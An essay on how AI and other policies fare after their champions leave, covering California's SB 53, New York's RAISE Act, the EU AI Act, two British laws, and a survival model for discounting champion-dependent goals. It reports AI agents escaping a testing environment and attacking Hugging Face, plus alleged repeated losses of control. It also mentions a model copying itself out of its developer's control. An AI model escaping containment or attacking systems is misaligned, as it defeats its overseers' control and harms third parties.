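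Kathy Hochul, New York's governor, signed the act that December on the condition that legislators amend it. The amendments dropped the prohibition, cut the fines to $1 million and $3 million, and brought most of the text close to California's. Bores and Gounardes kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and secured a new AI office in the state's financial regulator.

The two states ended up with similar laws despite having different sponsors and governors. In both, the legislature passed a strong bill and the governor accepted a weaker one. This suggests that the office of governor mattered more than Newsom's or Hochul's personality, since governors worry about employers and their own fundraising in a way that most state legislators don't. But Hochul borrowed from Newsom's law, so New York is not an independent test. If Newsom had signed SB 1047, she might have found it harder to insist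 on something weaker.

### Enforcing a promise to be careful

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains the reasoning behind SB 53. Lawmakers who act too early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. So the law lets companies design their own precautions, requires them to disclose the evidence and allows public bodies to check it. Much then depends on officials, who have to decide how detailed a company's framework must be and which incident reports deserve attention.

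This approach is weak because the company writes the promise it has to keep. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, which the company denied (Nolan (2026), *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). In September the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, made a similar complaint about the Astra models. OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including one on losing control of a model, but had not done so, according to Forlini (2026), *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*.

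SB 53 faced a more serious test in July 2026, when hundreds of AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. Pho reports that the state concluded the attack fell below the law's threshold for a reportable incident. The law counts a loss of control as reportable only if it causes death or injury, and other incidents must be close to catastrophic.

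SB 1047 would probably have covered the attack. It defined a safety incident to include a model acting on its own, without a user's request, in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. OpenAI could have disputed whether this attack raised that risk, but whether anyone had been hurt would not have been at issue. Wiener told Pho that Newsom should have accepted the original bill. Wiener is not neutral, but the wording of the two bills supports him on this point.

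Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, still subpoenaed OpenAI in September (California Attorney General (2026), in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*) and sued the company on 16 November. He accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law (Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). Both legal grounds are decades older than SB 53, but an unfair competition claim can rest on the breach of another law, so SB 53 might still play a part.

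California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and refused to give details of all the incidents. OpenAI replied that Bonta was singling it out for a problem every major laboratory has found. If the allegation is right, a prosecutor with a subpoena learned more about the incidents than the public had from a law meant to disclose them.

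The law had been in force for less than a year, so nobody can say yet whether enforcement will last. California's constitution should help, because voters elect the attorney general separately from the governor. A governor who lost interest in AI could not simply order Bonta to drop the case.

### Who will fix the law?

The Hugging Face attack changed some minds. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September, Newsom issued an order that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed (LAist, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*).

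His officials published their recommendations on 18 November. They want the state, rather than companies, to set minimum standards, and they want independent testing to be required both during a model's training and after its release. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state should also be able to order an emergency shutdown and to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor. Newsom had been the main obstacle to strict rules in 2024, but two years later he was proposing rules that went beyond SB 1047. He is also a likely candidate for president, and fear of AI had become widespread by then, so he may have changed his position more because of events than out of conviction.

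Most of these recommendations need legislation, and Newsom, whom term limits barred from running again, leaves office in early January 2027. Xavier Becerra, a Democrat and former state attorney general, won the election to succeed him. During the campaign, neither Becerra nor his Republican opponent would commit to Newsom's proposals, although Becerra's spokesman promised that the state would actively enforce its existing AI safety laws (Kuang (2026), in *Where do the candidates for California governor stand on AI regulations?*). Becerra made few firm commitments on any subject (Kuang (2026), in *Taxes, healthcare and the death penalty*), so his failure to commit to the AI proposals doesn't mean he opposes them.

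Wiener is leaving too. In November he won Nancy Pelosi's seat in Congress, beating Connie Chan, whom Pelosi had endorsed (CBS News' *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi*). Both people who shaped SB 53 will be gone from the state government just as the law needs amending. Possible replacements include state senator Jerry McNerney and assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. Newsom had recently signed McNerney's bill on independent organisations that check AI systems and Bauer-Kahan's bill creating a register of AI auditors. It is unclear whether they or anyone else will spend two years on a bill that a new governor might veto. Whether someone does will be a fairly good test of how much California's policy depended on Wiener.

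Wiener's new office is more prestigious but probably gives him less influence, since he was one of 40 state senators and will be one of 435 members of the House. Pho (2026) points out in *Scott Wiener was the AI-safety world's congressional pick* that he belongs to the new Democratic majority but, as a newcomer, has no guarantee of power over AI policy. He hopes to join a select committee on AI if Democrats create one, and wants a strong federal regulator and mandatory audits. He also opposes broad federal laws that would override state laws, according to Newsroom America's *Wiener, elected to Pelosi's San Francisco seat, vows quick push* (2026).

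Bores also ran for Congress in Manhattan, but lost the Democratic primary in June to Micah Lasher, another state assemblyman (CBS News' *Assemblyman Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic House primary in NY-12*). A political fund backed by AI investors spent millions of dollars against Bores, though he might have lost anyway because the primary was crowded and Lasher had strong local support. Wiener's campaign received more than $3 million in support from Public First Action, a group that favours AI regulation and gets much of its funding from Anthropic.

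The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, when Bores is due to leave the Assembly, though Gounardes and the new AI office may make up for his absence. The campaign against Bores could affect future bills more than the RAISE Act, because other ambitious legislators saw how it hurt him.

### A powerful sponsor without a bill

Chuck Schumer had far more power than Wiener or Bores. He was majority leader of the US Senate in 2023, so he could decide which bills came to a vote, and he made AI a personal priority. Between September and December he held nine closed "AI Insight Forums" where senators heard from company heads such as Elon Musk and Sam Altman, and from researchers, unions and civil rights groups. He organised the forums with another Democrat, Martin Heinrich, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds and Todd Young.

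In May 2024 the four senators published a roadmap that called for at least $32 billion a year in government spending on non-defence AI research and left most questions of regulation to the Senate's committees. Congress had passed no broad AI law by the time Republicans took control of the Senate in January 2025.

Schumer had his colleagues' attention and the authority to call a vote, but no bill for them to vote on. In Kingdon's terms, the policy window opened before the proposal was ready. Schumer began with discussions that he hoped would produce a draft, whereas Wiener had a draft from the start and made concessions to its opponents.

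That can't be the whole explanation. In September 2023 two other senators, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, published a detailed framework that included licences for advanced models, and it didn't become law either. A federal law needed 60 votes in the Senate, a majority in a Republican House and the president's signature, whereas in California Wiener's own party controlled the legislature and the governorship. Even if the Senate majority leader had put all his effort into one bill, he might still have lost, and he also had to get judges confirmed and keep the government funded.

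Congress did pass a narrower law, the Take It Down Act of May 2025, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including fakes made with AI. It had sponsors from both parties and the support of Melania Trump. Barmann notes that a comprehensive AI bill was still stuck in Congress in November 2026, even though OpenAI and Anthropic supported it. Agreement seems to be missing in Washington, and although a champion can sometimes create it, Schumer did not.

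### The EU AI Act without Breton and Tudorache

The European Union's AI Act regulates uses of AI according to their risk. It bans a few uses, such as scoring people on their social behaviour, and places heavy duties on "high-risk" ones, such as sorting job applications. Thierry Breton, the commissioner for the internal market, promoted it loudly from 2021. Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, and Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat, steered it through the European Parliament.

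Ursula von der Leyen promised AI legislation in 2019, before she took office as president of the European Commission, so the Act did not start with any of these legislators. Tudorache and Benifei had more effect on the rules for general-purpose models, such as the one behind ChatGPT. The Commission's original proposal had barely covered these models. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to replace the binding rules for them with voluntary codes. Parliament's negotiators refused, and the final Act kept the binding rules.

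The Act came into force on 1 August 2024, and within seven weeks its two best-known champions were both out of office. Tudorache had not stood in that summer's European election. Breton resigned on 16 September, complaining that von der Leyen had asked France to nominate somebody else.

The Act is still law. Its bans took effect in February 2025 and its duties for general-purpose models that August. But in November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. In May 2026, negotiators for Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the rules for most high-risk uses from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2028. So the largest part of the Act does not yet apply. For example, a job applicant whom an AI system wrongly rejects in early 2027 will not have the protection Parliament voted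 for in 2024.

Several facts suggest that the Act was not weakened because its champions left, although the timing fits. The Commission had started postponing and trimming other laws earlier in 2025, including those that make companies report on their environmental impact and check their suppliers, and neither Breton's exit nor Tudorache's can explain those changes. Benifei was still in Parliament and opposed weakening the Act, but it was delayed anyway. The rules for general-purpose models, the part of the Act where Tudorache's influence is clearest, barely changed.

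Wider economic politics explains more. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, warned in a report for the Commission that Europe was falling behind the United States and China, partly because of its regulations. Dozens of large European companies asked for a pause, the Trump administration attacked the EU's digital rules, and the French and German leaders wanted relief for their own industries. The bodies writing the technical standards for compliance were also far behind schedule, so even an enthusiast could have defended some delay.

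Breton might have made a small difference had he stayed. As late as July 2025 the Commission insisted there would be no pause, then reversed its position within four months. A combative commissioner who thought of the Act as his own could have slowed the reversal or demanded a shorter delay. But he would have been arguing against the Commission's president and most national governments, and he had already lost one fight with her.

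The omnibus also shows the limits of counting veto players. Amending the Act required the agreement of the same three institutions that had passed it, which should have made it very stable, but this requirement gave little protection once all three had moved in the same direction.

### Two British promises

Britain's Climate Change Act 2008 and its 2015 foreign aid law both tried to bind future governments to a numerical target. The climate law has constrained governments for eighteen years, while the aid law did so for about five.

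The Climate Change Act had several champions. Friends of the Earth began campaigning for it in 2005. David Cameron, then leader of the Conservative opposition, took up the idea, and David Miliband, the Labour environment secretary, published a draft in 2007. His brother Ed saw the bill into law and raised the target from a 60% cut in emissions by 2050 to 80%. The parties were competing to look greener, and the House of Commons passed the bill by 463 votes to 3.

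The law requires ministers to set a limit on Britain's emissions for each five-year period, about twelve years before the period begins. The Climate Change Committee, an independent body of experts, advises on the level, and ministers who reject its advice have to give reasons. Ministers must then publish policies for meeting the limit. Every year the committee reports to Parliament on progress, and the government has to reply. Campaigners can also go to court, and in 2022 and 2024 judges ruled that the government's published plans were inadequate.

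All the original champions had left government by 2016, yet in 2019 Theresa May raised the UK's emissions target to net zero. Parliament approved the change through a short order, without needing a new Act. UK emissions have fallen to about half their 1990 level.

Michael Moore, a Liberal Democrat, introduced the foreign aid law as a private member's bill, which a backbench MP sponsors instead of a minister. It required the government to spend 0.7% of national income on aid every year, a target Britain had first met in 2013. The bill passed in March 2015, and Moore lost his seat two months later.

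His exit made no visible difference, since governments kept to the target through 2020. Then the pandemic damaged the public finances, and in November 2020 the chancellor, Rishi Sunak, announced a cut to 0.5%, three years before he championed AI safety at Bletchley. Ministers first said they would need to change the law, then decided they didn't. In February 2025 Starmer announced a further cut, to 0.3% by 2027, to pay for defence. Parliament has not repealed the 2015 Act, which still requires 0.7%.

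The government could do this because, under Moore's Act, ministers who miss the target only have to explain why in a statement to Parliament, which may cite economic circumstances. The Act rules out any other form of accountability, so a charity can't ask a court to order the spending. No independent committee sets a path for spending or assesses the explanation. The people most harmed by the cut live abroad and can't vote in Britain, while the Treasury saved over £4 billion in the first year.

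The climate law did better on each of these points. Companies had also invested heavily in wind farms and electricity cables because they assumed the law would last, which is the kind of policy feedback Pierson described.

But luck also helped the Climate Change Act last. The 2008 recession and the closure of coal power stations made the first emissions limits easy to meet, so no government had to choose between the law and something voters badly wanted. With the aid law, the government faced that choice in the law's sixth year. Ministers could also weaken climate policy without amending the Act, as Sunak did in 2023 when he postponed the ban on new petrol cars from 2030 to 2035.

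The Act now faces its first serious threat. In October 2025 Kemi Badenoch, the Conservative leader, promised to repeal it, although her party had helped create it and later toughened it. Reform UK, the populist party that led opinion polls for much of 2025, also wants to abandon net zero. A majority government of either party could repeal the Act in a few months. The committee can criticise ministers but can't stop Parliament from abolishing it.

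The 463 to 3 vote therefore protected the law only while the parties agreed. When Badenoch changed her party's position, hardly any of the MPs who had voted for the law in 2008 were still in the Commons to object.

### What a statute adds

No legislature has repealed any of the five laws these politicians passed, although New York's has yet to take effect. By contrast, Trump revoked Biden's order on AI on his first day back in office. Passing a statute clearly gives a policy more time, which can be valuable because a successor who is merely indifferent will usually leave the law alone. Lewis also found that agencies created by statute tended to last longer.

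Functional survival is much less certain. The aid target has lost its force, the EU has postponed the largest part of its AI Act, and the two American laws are too new to judge. Only the climate law has clearly kept working for more than a decade. These five laws are not a random sample, so the proportions mean little, but they show that a statute can remain law while the government openly does something else.

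AI laws would probably benefit most from a permanent expert body that must report publicly and that ministers must answer. SB 1047's Board of Frontier Models might have grown into one. Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology recommends changes to the law every year, according to the Governor of California (2025), but nobody has to adopt them. The 2026 recommendations came from experts whom Newsom convened by an order that Becerra can ignore. Giving outsiders a right to go to court would also help, because only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53.

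AI laws also need updating more often than laws on aid. May could tighten Britain's climate target with a short order, but California's legislature has to pass a new bill to lower the threshold, which was too high to cover the Hugging Face attack. Each bill needs a sponsor willing to fight the same companies again. California is unlikely to lose its law because of Wiener's departure, but it could well be left with the 2025 version for years.

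## How much to discount a goal that depends on a champion

Suppose a foundation is deciding at the end of 2026 whether to fund research on how the Manchester Compact could work. Its staff like the proposal, but the compact depends heavily on Burnham, and recent British prime ministers have not lasted long. The foundation has to decide how much this reduces the compact's value. A simple survival model gives a rough answer, though it is probably most useful for showing which facts are worth finding out.

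### A model with two stages

In the first stage the champion is in place, and in the second the champion has gone. The model needs three yearly rates:

- $\lambda$ is the exit hazard, the rate at which the champion leaves, given that they are still in place.
- $k$ is the rate at which the measure ends while the champion stays.
- $m$ is the rate at which the measure ends after the champion has gone.

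An exit hazard of 0.4 means the champion stays 2.5 years on average and has about a 33% chance of leaving in any one year. The five prime ministers before Burnham averaged about two years each, so 0.4 is slightly low for that job.

A measure can still be in place at year $T$ in two ways. The champion may have stayed throughout while the measure escaped the ordinary risk $k$. Writing $a = \lambda + k$, the chance of this is $e^{-\lambda T}e^{-kT} = e^{-aT}$. Or the champion may have left at some earlier time $t$, in which case the measure survived $t$ years at rate $k$ and the other $T-t$ years at rate $m$. Adding up over every possible $t$ gives

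$$\int_0^T \lambda e^{-\lambda t}\,e^{-kt}\,e^{-m(T-t)}\,dt = \lambda\,\frac{e^{-mT}-e^{-aT}}{a-m}$$

The chance of survival to year $T$ is the sum of the two:

$$S(T) = e^{-aT} + \lambda\,\frac{e^{-mT}-e^{-aT}}{a-m}, \qquad a \neq m$$

If $a$ happens to equal $m$, the second term becomes $\lambda T e^{-aT}$.

With $\lambda$ at 0.4 and $k$ at 0.02, a measure whose champion never left would have a 94% chance of lasting three years and an 82% chance of lasting ten. The discounts in the table show how much the champion's possible exit reduces those chances.

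| Rate after exit ($m$) | Survives 3 years | Survives 10 years | Discount at 3 years | Discount at 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 86% | 46% | 9% | 44% |
| 0.5 | 59% | 6% | 38% | 93% |

The right discount ranges from 9% to 93%, even though the exit hazard is the same in every cell, because it depends on when the measure has to work and what happens to it after the champion leaves. If the measure does equal good in each of the next ten years, the discount is 19% with the lower $m$ and 54% with the higher $m$.

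With $m$ at 0.5, halving $m$ raises ten-year survival from 6% to 17%, about as much as halving the exit hazard $\lambda$, which raises it to 19%. But analysts usually know much more about $\lambda$, because most leaders last between one year and eight, and election dates and term limits are public. The plausible range for $m$ is wider, from about 0.04, which is near the average for American agencies, to well over 1 for an order that the next president has promised to revoke. If $m$ is no higher than $k$, the champion's exit does no harm however soon it comes.

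Some champions leave on a known date, as Newsom will in January 2027. If the champion leaves at year $\tau$, a measure's chance of surviving to a later year $T$ is $e^{-k\tau-m(T-\tau)}$. With $m$ at 0.5, a measure has a 74% chance of lasting three years if its champion is certain to leave after 2.5 years, compared with 59% if 2.5 years is only the average. The certainty no longer helps at ten years, when the chance of survival is 2%.

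### Estimating the rate after exit

The cases in Britain and the United States suggest what to look for.

| Feature | Sign of a low $m$ | Sign of a high $m$ |
|---|---|---|
| Institutional form | A statute with an outside watchdog, like Britain's climate law | A successor can end it alone, as Trump did with Biden's AI order |
| Cross-party support | The opposition has promised to keep or strengthen it | The opposition has promised to repeal it |
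| Funding | The government has signed the contract, as with Isambard-AI | Ministers have announced the money but not budgeted it |
| Staff | Its early leaders stay in government | Its director leaves with the champion |
| Likely successors | The main rivals have backed it | A rival wants the money for something else |

An analyst can put a number on this by starting from the rate at which the American agencies in Lewis's study ended, about 0.04 a year. His results imply that the rate is about 2.8 times as high when the other party takes full control, which gives about 0.11. That figure is a little too high, because the 0.04 average already includes some years under hostile governments. With the same champion as before, ten-year survival would be 70% at the lower rate and 43% at the higher one. But if the true rate is half or double 0.11, the 43% becomes 63% or 21%. The range for a single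 AI office should probably be at least that wide.

It is no easier to predict whether an executive order will last. About 75% of them have never been revoked, according to Lowande and Poznansky, but that figure is less reassuring once one considers who the next president is. They point out that George W. Bush and Trump both opposed the government's environmental justice office but left in force the Clinton order behind it. Trump then revoked the order in January 2025, on the second day of his second term, after leaving it in place for all four years of his first.

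Laine's 2026 dissertation, *Left, Right, Left*, analysed 8,304 executive orders and presidential memoranda issued since 1945. The best predictors of a reversal were the policy's age, whether presidents had reversed it before and how visible it was. Since 1995, presidents have increasingly reversed policies about values and identity rather than practical problems. An order about political bias in chatbots should therefore have a higher $m$ than one about computing power for universities, even if the same president signed both.

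Old averages may also be too low for current politics. Trump issued 217 executive orders in about the first ten months of his second term, compared with an average of 46 a year over the previous fifty years. But the ban on selling China the most advanced chips survived the change from Biden to Trump, so an analyst can't assign a successor one value of $m$ for everything the champion built.

When $m$ is uncertain, the right step is to average the survival chances, not the rates. If $m$ is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5, ten-year survival is halfway between 46% and 6%, or 26%. Putting the average rate of 0.3 into the formula gives only 13%. A measure's long-run chance of survival comes mostly from the possibility that the champion's successors are friendly, which a single average rate hides.

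A constant $m$ can also misrepresent how the risk changes over time. New leaders often decide what to do with inherited projects in their first weeks, as Burnham did with the technology department. Suppose instead that the successor has a 50% chance of closing the measure immediately, and that a measure that survives this faces only the ordinary risk of 0.02 a year. Survival to year three is 61%, almost the same as with a constant $m$ of 0.5, but survival to year ten is 42% instead of 6%. An analyst can't tell which model is right from a few years of experience after a champion's exit, so it helps to know whether the successor has reviewed the measure or just hasn't got round to it.

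### Finished work, slow decline and better successors

Some measures do most of their good by producing something that lasts. If the work takes a year on average and finishes at a constant rate $c$, the chance of completing it before the champion leaves or the measure ends is

$$\frac{c}{c+\lambda+k} = \frac{1}{1.42} \approx 70\%$$

If the work takes two years on average, the chance is 54%. Both figures are minimums, because officials may finish the work after the champion has gone. Once the work is finished, the champion's exit doesn't matter much. Countries had already given up uranium during Obama's summits, and companies and researchers already have copies of the British institute's free testing software. Harmful outputs last too. A president who opposes selling advanced chips to China can stop the next shipment but can't retrieve the chips that Nvidia has already delivered.

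The opposite problem is a measure that survives on paper while its work shrinks. Suppose a measure loses capacity at a yearly rate $g$ after the champion's exit. Replacing $m$ with $m+g$ in the same formula gives the expected work remaining at year $T$. With $m$ at 0.1 and $g$ at 0.2, a measure has a 46% chance of formally existing after ten years, but its expected work is only 13% of the original amount. That value of $g$ is not extreme, since the International Atomic Energy Agency's spending on nuclear security fell at nearly that rate in the two or three years after Obama's summits ended.

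Successors can also improve on what they inherit, which the basic model leaves out. Suppose there is a 25% chance that the next leader triples a testing institute's capacity, a 50% chance of no change and a 25% chance of closure. Expected capacity is $0.25 \times 3 + 0.5 \times 1 = 1.25$ times what it was, so the institute becomes more valuable on average when the champion leaves, and the discount should be negative. Such a gain is most likely where the first champion was keen but short of money, or was early to a problem that later became obvious. Some measures also come back after they end. Lowande and Poznansky describe how presidents have alternately imposed and lifted a ban on aid to foreign organisations that provide abortions since Reagan introduced it.

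### Several goals with one champion

Burnham is behind the Manchester Compact, the Cabinet committee on AI and the AI Taskforce, so a foundation that supported work connected with all three may have spread its risk less than it thinks. Suppose each has a 59% chance of lasting three years, as in the model with $m$ at 0.5. If their fates were independent, the chance of all three being gone by then would be $0.41^3$, or about 7%.

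But all three would lose Burnham at the same time. If he leaves after three months, they will be without him for most of the period. Averaged over his possible departure dates, the chance that all three end is about 16%, even if each ends independently of the others once he has left. If a single successor keeps or scraps all three together, the chance could be as high as 41%.

The chance that all three survive also rises, from 20% to 34%, because he may well stay. The expected number of survivors is about 1.8 either way. So relying on one champion makes both total failure and total success more likely, which is bad when any one of the goals would be enough but good when they are useful only together.

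*AI Preparedness*, a 2026 report from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, recommends twenty policies for Europe and warns that leaving some out would undermine the rest. For example, a jointly run European research centre modelled on CERN would need computing power from special zones with faster planning permission. If the centre is useless without the zones, it may be better to make one determined commissioner responsible for both than to divide them between two commissioners, because the centre would then fail if either commissioner did.

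Having several champions doesn't always spread the risk, because two ministers in the same cabinet usually lose office in the same election. A legislator in another party, an official with a permanent post, or a champion in another country gives better protection, although a general loss of interest in AI safety could affect all of them.

### Reasons not to discount

A heavy discount can lead a planner to drop the only version of a goal that has a real chance. Suppose a goal with a champion has a 50% chance of adoption and, if adopted, a 20% chance of still working ten years later. Its overall chance is 10%. A similar goal without a champion might have only an 8% chance of adoption but an 80% chance of lasting, or about 6% overall. The first goal is more likely to succeed, even though it is much less likely to last once adopted. Dependence on a champion partly reflects how much that person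 contributes, and an analyst who counts only the risk of losing the champion ignores that contribution.

Adoption can matter for a long time. In American states since 1900, policies that narrowly won a referendum have been over 40 percentage points more likely to be in force decades later than policies that narrowly lost. So a policy that misses its chance often isn't adopted later, even if it had about as much support as one that passed.

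A first defeat isn't always final, though. *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure* (Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz, 2023) found that towns where a local vote on preserving land barely failed held about 0.5 more such referendums afterwards than comparable towns, so campaigners often tried again. Wiener also tried again in California. Trying again is harder with a summit or an international agreement. Britain last held the G20 presidency in 2009, and anyone who misses the chance in 2027 can't just ask for another in 2028.

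The timing of AI progress also favours acting early. If the most dangerous period is the next three years, a measure with $m$ at 0.5 needs a discount of 38% rather than 93%, and the ten-year figure hardly matters. CFG rates six of its twenty policies as very urgent because delay would make them much less effective or close off later options. This argument is strong for measures that work immediately, such as access to models before release. It is weaker for a research institute that needs five years to hire and train people, because the institute would be only half built if its champion left early.

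The discount may also count the same risk twice. Suppose an expert puts a programme's chance of still working in three years at 50%. If the expert has already allowed for the champion's exit, multiplying by the 59% survival rate gives 29%, which is far too low. Discounting a base rate can cause the same error, because the agencies Lewis studied lost their original supporters at various points and their average closure rate already reflects this. The remedy is to ask experts for two estimates, one assuming the champion stays and one assuming an early exit, and then combine them.

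Discounts can also be self-fulfilling. If funders, scientists and foreign governments expect a project to collapse when its sponsor leaves, they won't commit to it, and it will have fewer defenders when the sponsor does leave.

These are good reasons to discount carefully, but only the point about double counting justifies a smaller discount. The others concern adoption and timing, which an analyst can include directly. A goal with a champion should get full credit for its better chance of adoption, then a discount for the years in which it has to work.

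### Acting now or making it last

A champion with perhaps two or three years in power has a slightly different decision to make, between setting up a weak measure immediately and spending the time on a stronger one.

To compare these with the model, suppose a quick version, such as an order, has $m$ at 0.5, and a durable version, such as a statute with its own budget, has $m$ at 0.1. The durable version takes a year to negotiate, and even if the champion stays for that year, there is only a 50% chance that the legislature agrees. As before, the exit hazard is 0.4 and $k$ is 0.02.

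| Strategy | In place at year 3 | In place at year 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Quick version only | 59% | 6% |
| Hold out for the durable version | 31% | 17% |
| Quick version first, then try to make it durable | 64% | 19% |

Starting quickly and then working on durability does best at both dates. The quick version protects against the champion leaving early, and a champion who stays can still try to replace it with something better. But this assumes that the order doesn't make the statute harder to pass. If it cuts the chance that the legislature agrees from 50% to below about 41%, holding out becomes the better choice for a ten-year goal, though it remains much worse for a three-year one.

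Even without a statute, a policy can be made more durable by giving companies a reason to support it. *The Effect of Near-Term Policy Choices on Long-Term Greenhouse Gas Transformation Pathways* (2015) describes a computer simulation in which companies choose technologies and lobby the government, and their lobbying affects how strict later climate policy becomes. In the simulation, emissions fell faster over the long run if the government returned the money from a carbon price to companies in proportion to their market share, which gave the companies that gained a reason to keep the policy going. A government could try something similar by charging AI developers for safety tests and giving part of the money to firms that do well on them, though this might leave the largest developers with too much influence over the tests.

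Such support is hard to build because of what economists call time inconsistency, where a promise that is best to make today is no longer best to keep when the time comes. Sprinz and Tørstad (2026), in *The Enduring Credibility Challenge of Long-Term Global Environmental Policy*, reviewed 25 years of research on environmental policy and found that this problem persisted throughout. They also found that scholars now pay more attention to conflicts over who gains and loses from climate policy, and less to the difficulty of getting countries to cooperate. This is a reason for a champion to spend the second year finding allies who would lose money or power if the measure ended.

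### Planning without a single probability

All of these calculations need a value for $m$, and nobody knows $m$ to within a factor of two. Robert Lempert and others at RAND, an American research institute, developed a computer-based form of robustness analysis for such cases, called robust decision making. Analysts run a proposed plan through hundreds or thousands of possible futures and look for the conditions in which it fails. They then change the plan to deal with those conditions and test it again. In *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013) contrast this with the usual practice of using models and data to describe one best-estimate future. In an early application, RAND researchers tested carbon taxes and technology subsidies against 1,611 futures and found that a combination of the two was more robust than either alone.

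The survival model can serve as the simulator. Suppose the plan fails if the measure has less than a 50% chance of being in place at year ten, and let the exit hazard vary from 0.2 to 1, so that the champion stays for an average of between five years and one. The plan passes if $m$ is below about 0.12 when the hazard is 0.2 and below about 0.075 when it is 1, which is a small change in the threshold for a fivefold change in the hazard. The exit hazard matters much more if the test is applied at year three. The plan then passes whatever $m$ is when the hazard is 0.2, but $m$ has to be below about 0.35 when the hazard is 1. A planner with a ten-year goal can therefore concentrate mostly on what the successors will do, while a planner with a three-year goal also has to study when the champion will leave.

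The next table uses the same method to compare the three strategies above by the chance that a measure is in place if the champion leaves after six months or after six years. The only change is that passing the quick version first now cuts the chance of getting the durable one from 50% to 30%.

| Future | Quick version only | Hold out for durable version | Quick, then durable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves after 6 months, matters in year 3 | 28% | 0% | 28% |
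| Leaves after 6 months, matters in year 10 | 1% | 0% | 1% |
| Stays 6 years, matters in year 3 | 94% | 48% | 94% |
| Stays 6 years, matters in year 10 | 12% | 30% | 26% |

A strategy's regret in a given future is the gap between its result and the best available result in that future. The largest regret is 18 percentage points for the quick version alone, 46 for holding out and 4 for doing both. Someone who thinks Burnham will be gone by summer and someone who expects him to win two elections could therefore agree to do both without settling who is right. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, argues that methods of this kind can repair broken conversations between experts, decision-makers and the public, partly because people can agree on a plan without agreeing on a forecast.

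Every strategy fails if the champion leaves after six months and the measure matters only in year ten. Robust decision making doesn't show whether that future is likely enough to justify abandoning the goal, so the foundation has to estimate the odds, at least roughly. It seems best to use the stress test to improve the plan and a range of probabilities to decide whether to fund the improved plan.

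Planners also have to judge which futures to consider, and they can leave out the awkward ones. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, applies robust decision making to AI companies' safety policies and argues that these cover preventing disasters but not responding together when prevention fails. He proposes a public registry where companies, governments and operators of critical infrastructure would file plans in advance for particular crises, such as a model copying itself out of its developer's control or cyberattacks that damage safety in biology laboratories. A public authority would run the registry and could reward good plans with access to public computing power. A useful addition would be a scenario in which the minister who set up the registry has left and the successor wants to spend the computing power on something else.

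### Rankings of AI governance goals

If champion dependence can justify a discount of 9% or 93%, it could easily change the order of a list of priorities, but the published lists don't include a separate score for it.

The best-known survey of AI governance goals is probably *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, by Rethink Priorities, a think tank that advises funders. In October and November 2022 it sent questions to 229 people it believed knew the field, and 107 replied. They said how they would feel about funding going to each of 53 intermediate goals, which are more specific than "reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe" but less specific than a particular project. They also gave their general plan for managing advanced AI, suggested other goals, estimated the risk of an existential catastrophe and predicted when AI would transform society. None of the questions distinguished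 goals that many governments would pursue from goals that a single leader would have to push through.

Respondents may have taken a goal's dependence on a champion into account when they rated it. If so, the ratings already include a discount of unknown size, and a foundation that applied its own would count the risk twice.

The survey's date is also a problem. It closed around the time of ChatGPT's release, and one of its organisers later said that events since then had opened policy windows and greatly changed the work to be done. Few respondents could have expected a British prime minister to call a summit on extreme risks within a year. A list of priorities can go out of date when a champion appears as easily as when one leaves.

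Newer exercises cover feasibility, which comes closer. For *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), 76 experts rated 27 measures on effectiveness and feasibility. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) reports what experts on European AI policy think desirable and, separately, what they think probable. But a measure that is feasible because every party supports it would get the same score as one that is feasible because one commissioner is determined to have it.

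*Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which twenty-four American experts answered the same questions about eleven kinds of measure over several rounds. They rated voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks as the most promising, and mandatory audits and standards as among the least. By the final round they had become more sceptical about the feasibility of most options, and they thought broad federal action unlikely for five to ten years.

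The rounds took place in January and February 2025, just as Trump took office and revoked Biden's AI order, which very likely affected the experts' answers. Five to ten years is also long enough for at least one more change of president. Less than two years after the rounds, Newsom's officials were recommending mandatory independent testing in California, so what looked feasible depended a good deal on when the experts answered and which government they had in mind.

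CFG's report comes closest to a robustness test. Its staff began with more than forty policies and kept twenty that did well in five futures: AI progress slows down, a few companies dominate, the United States and China race, governments cooperate after a serious incident, or AI takes over its own development. Seven staff members also scored each policy's political tractability from 1 to 3, based on current institutions and political appetite. None of the five futures changes who governs. A policy that scores 3 because today's Commission likes it keeps that score in all five, even though von der Leyen's term ends in 2029 and some of these futures extend beyond it.

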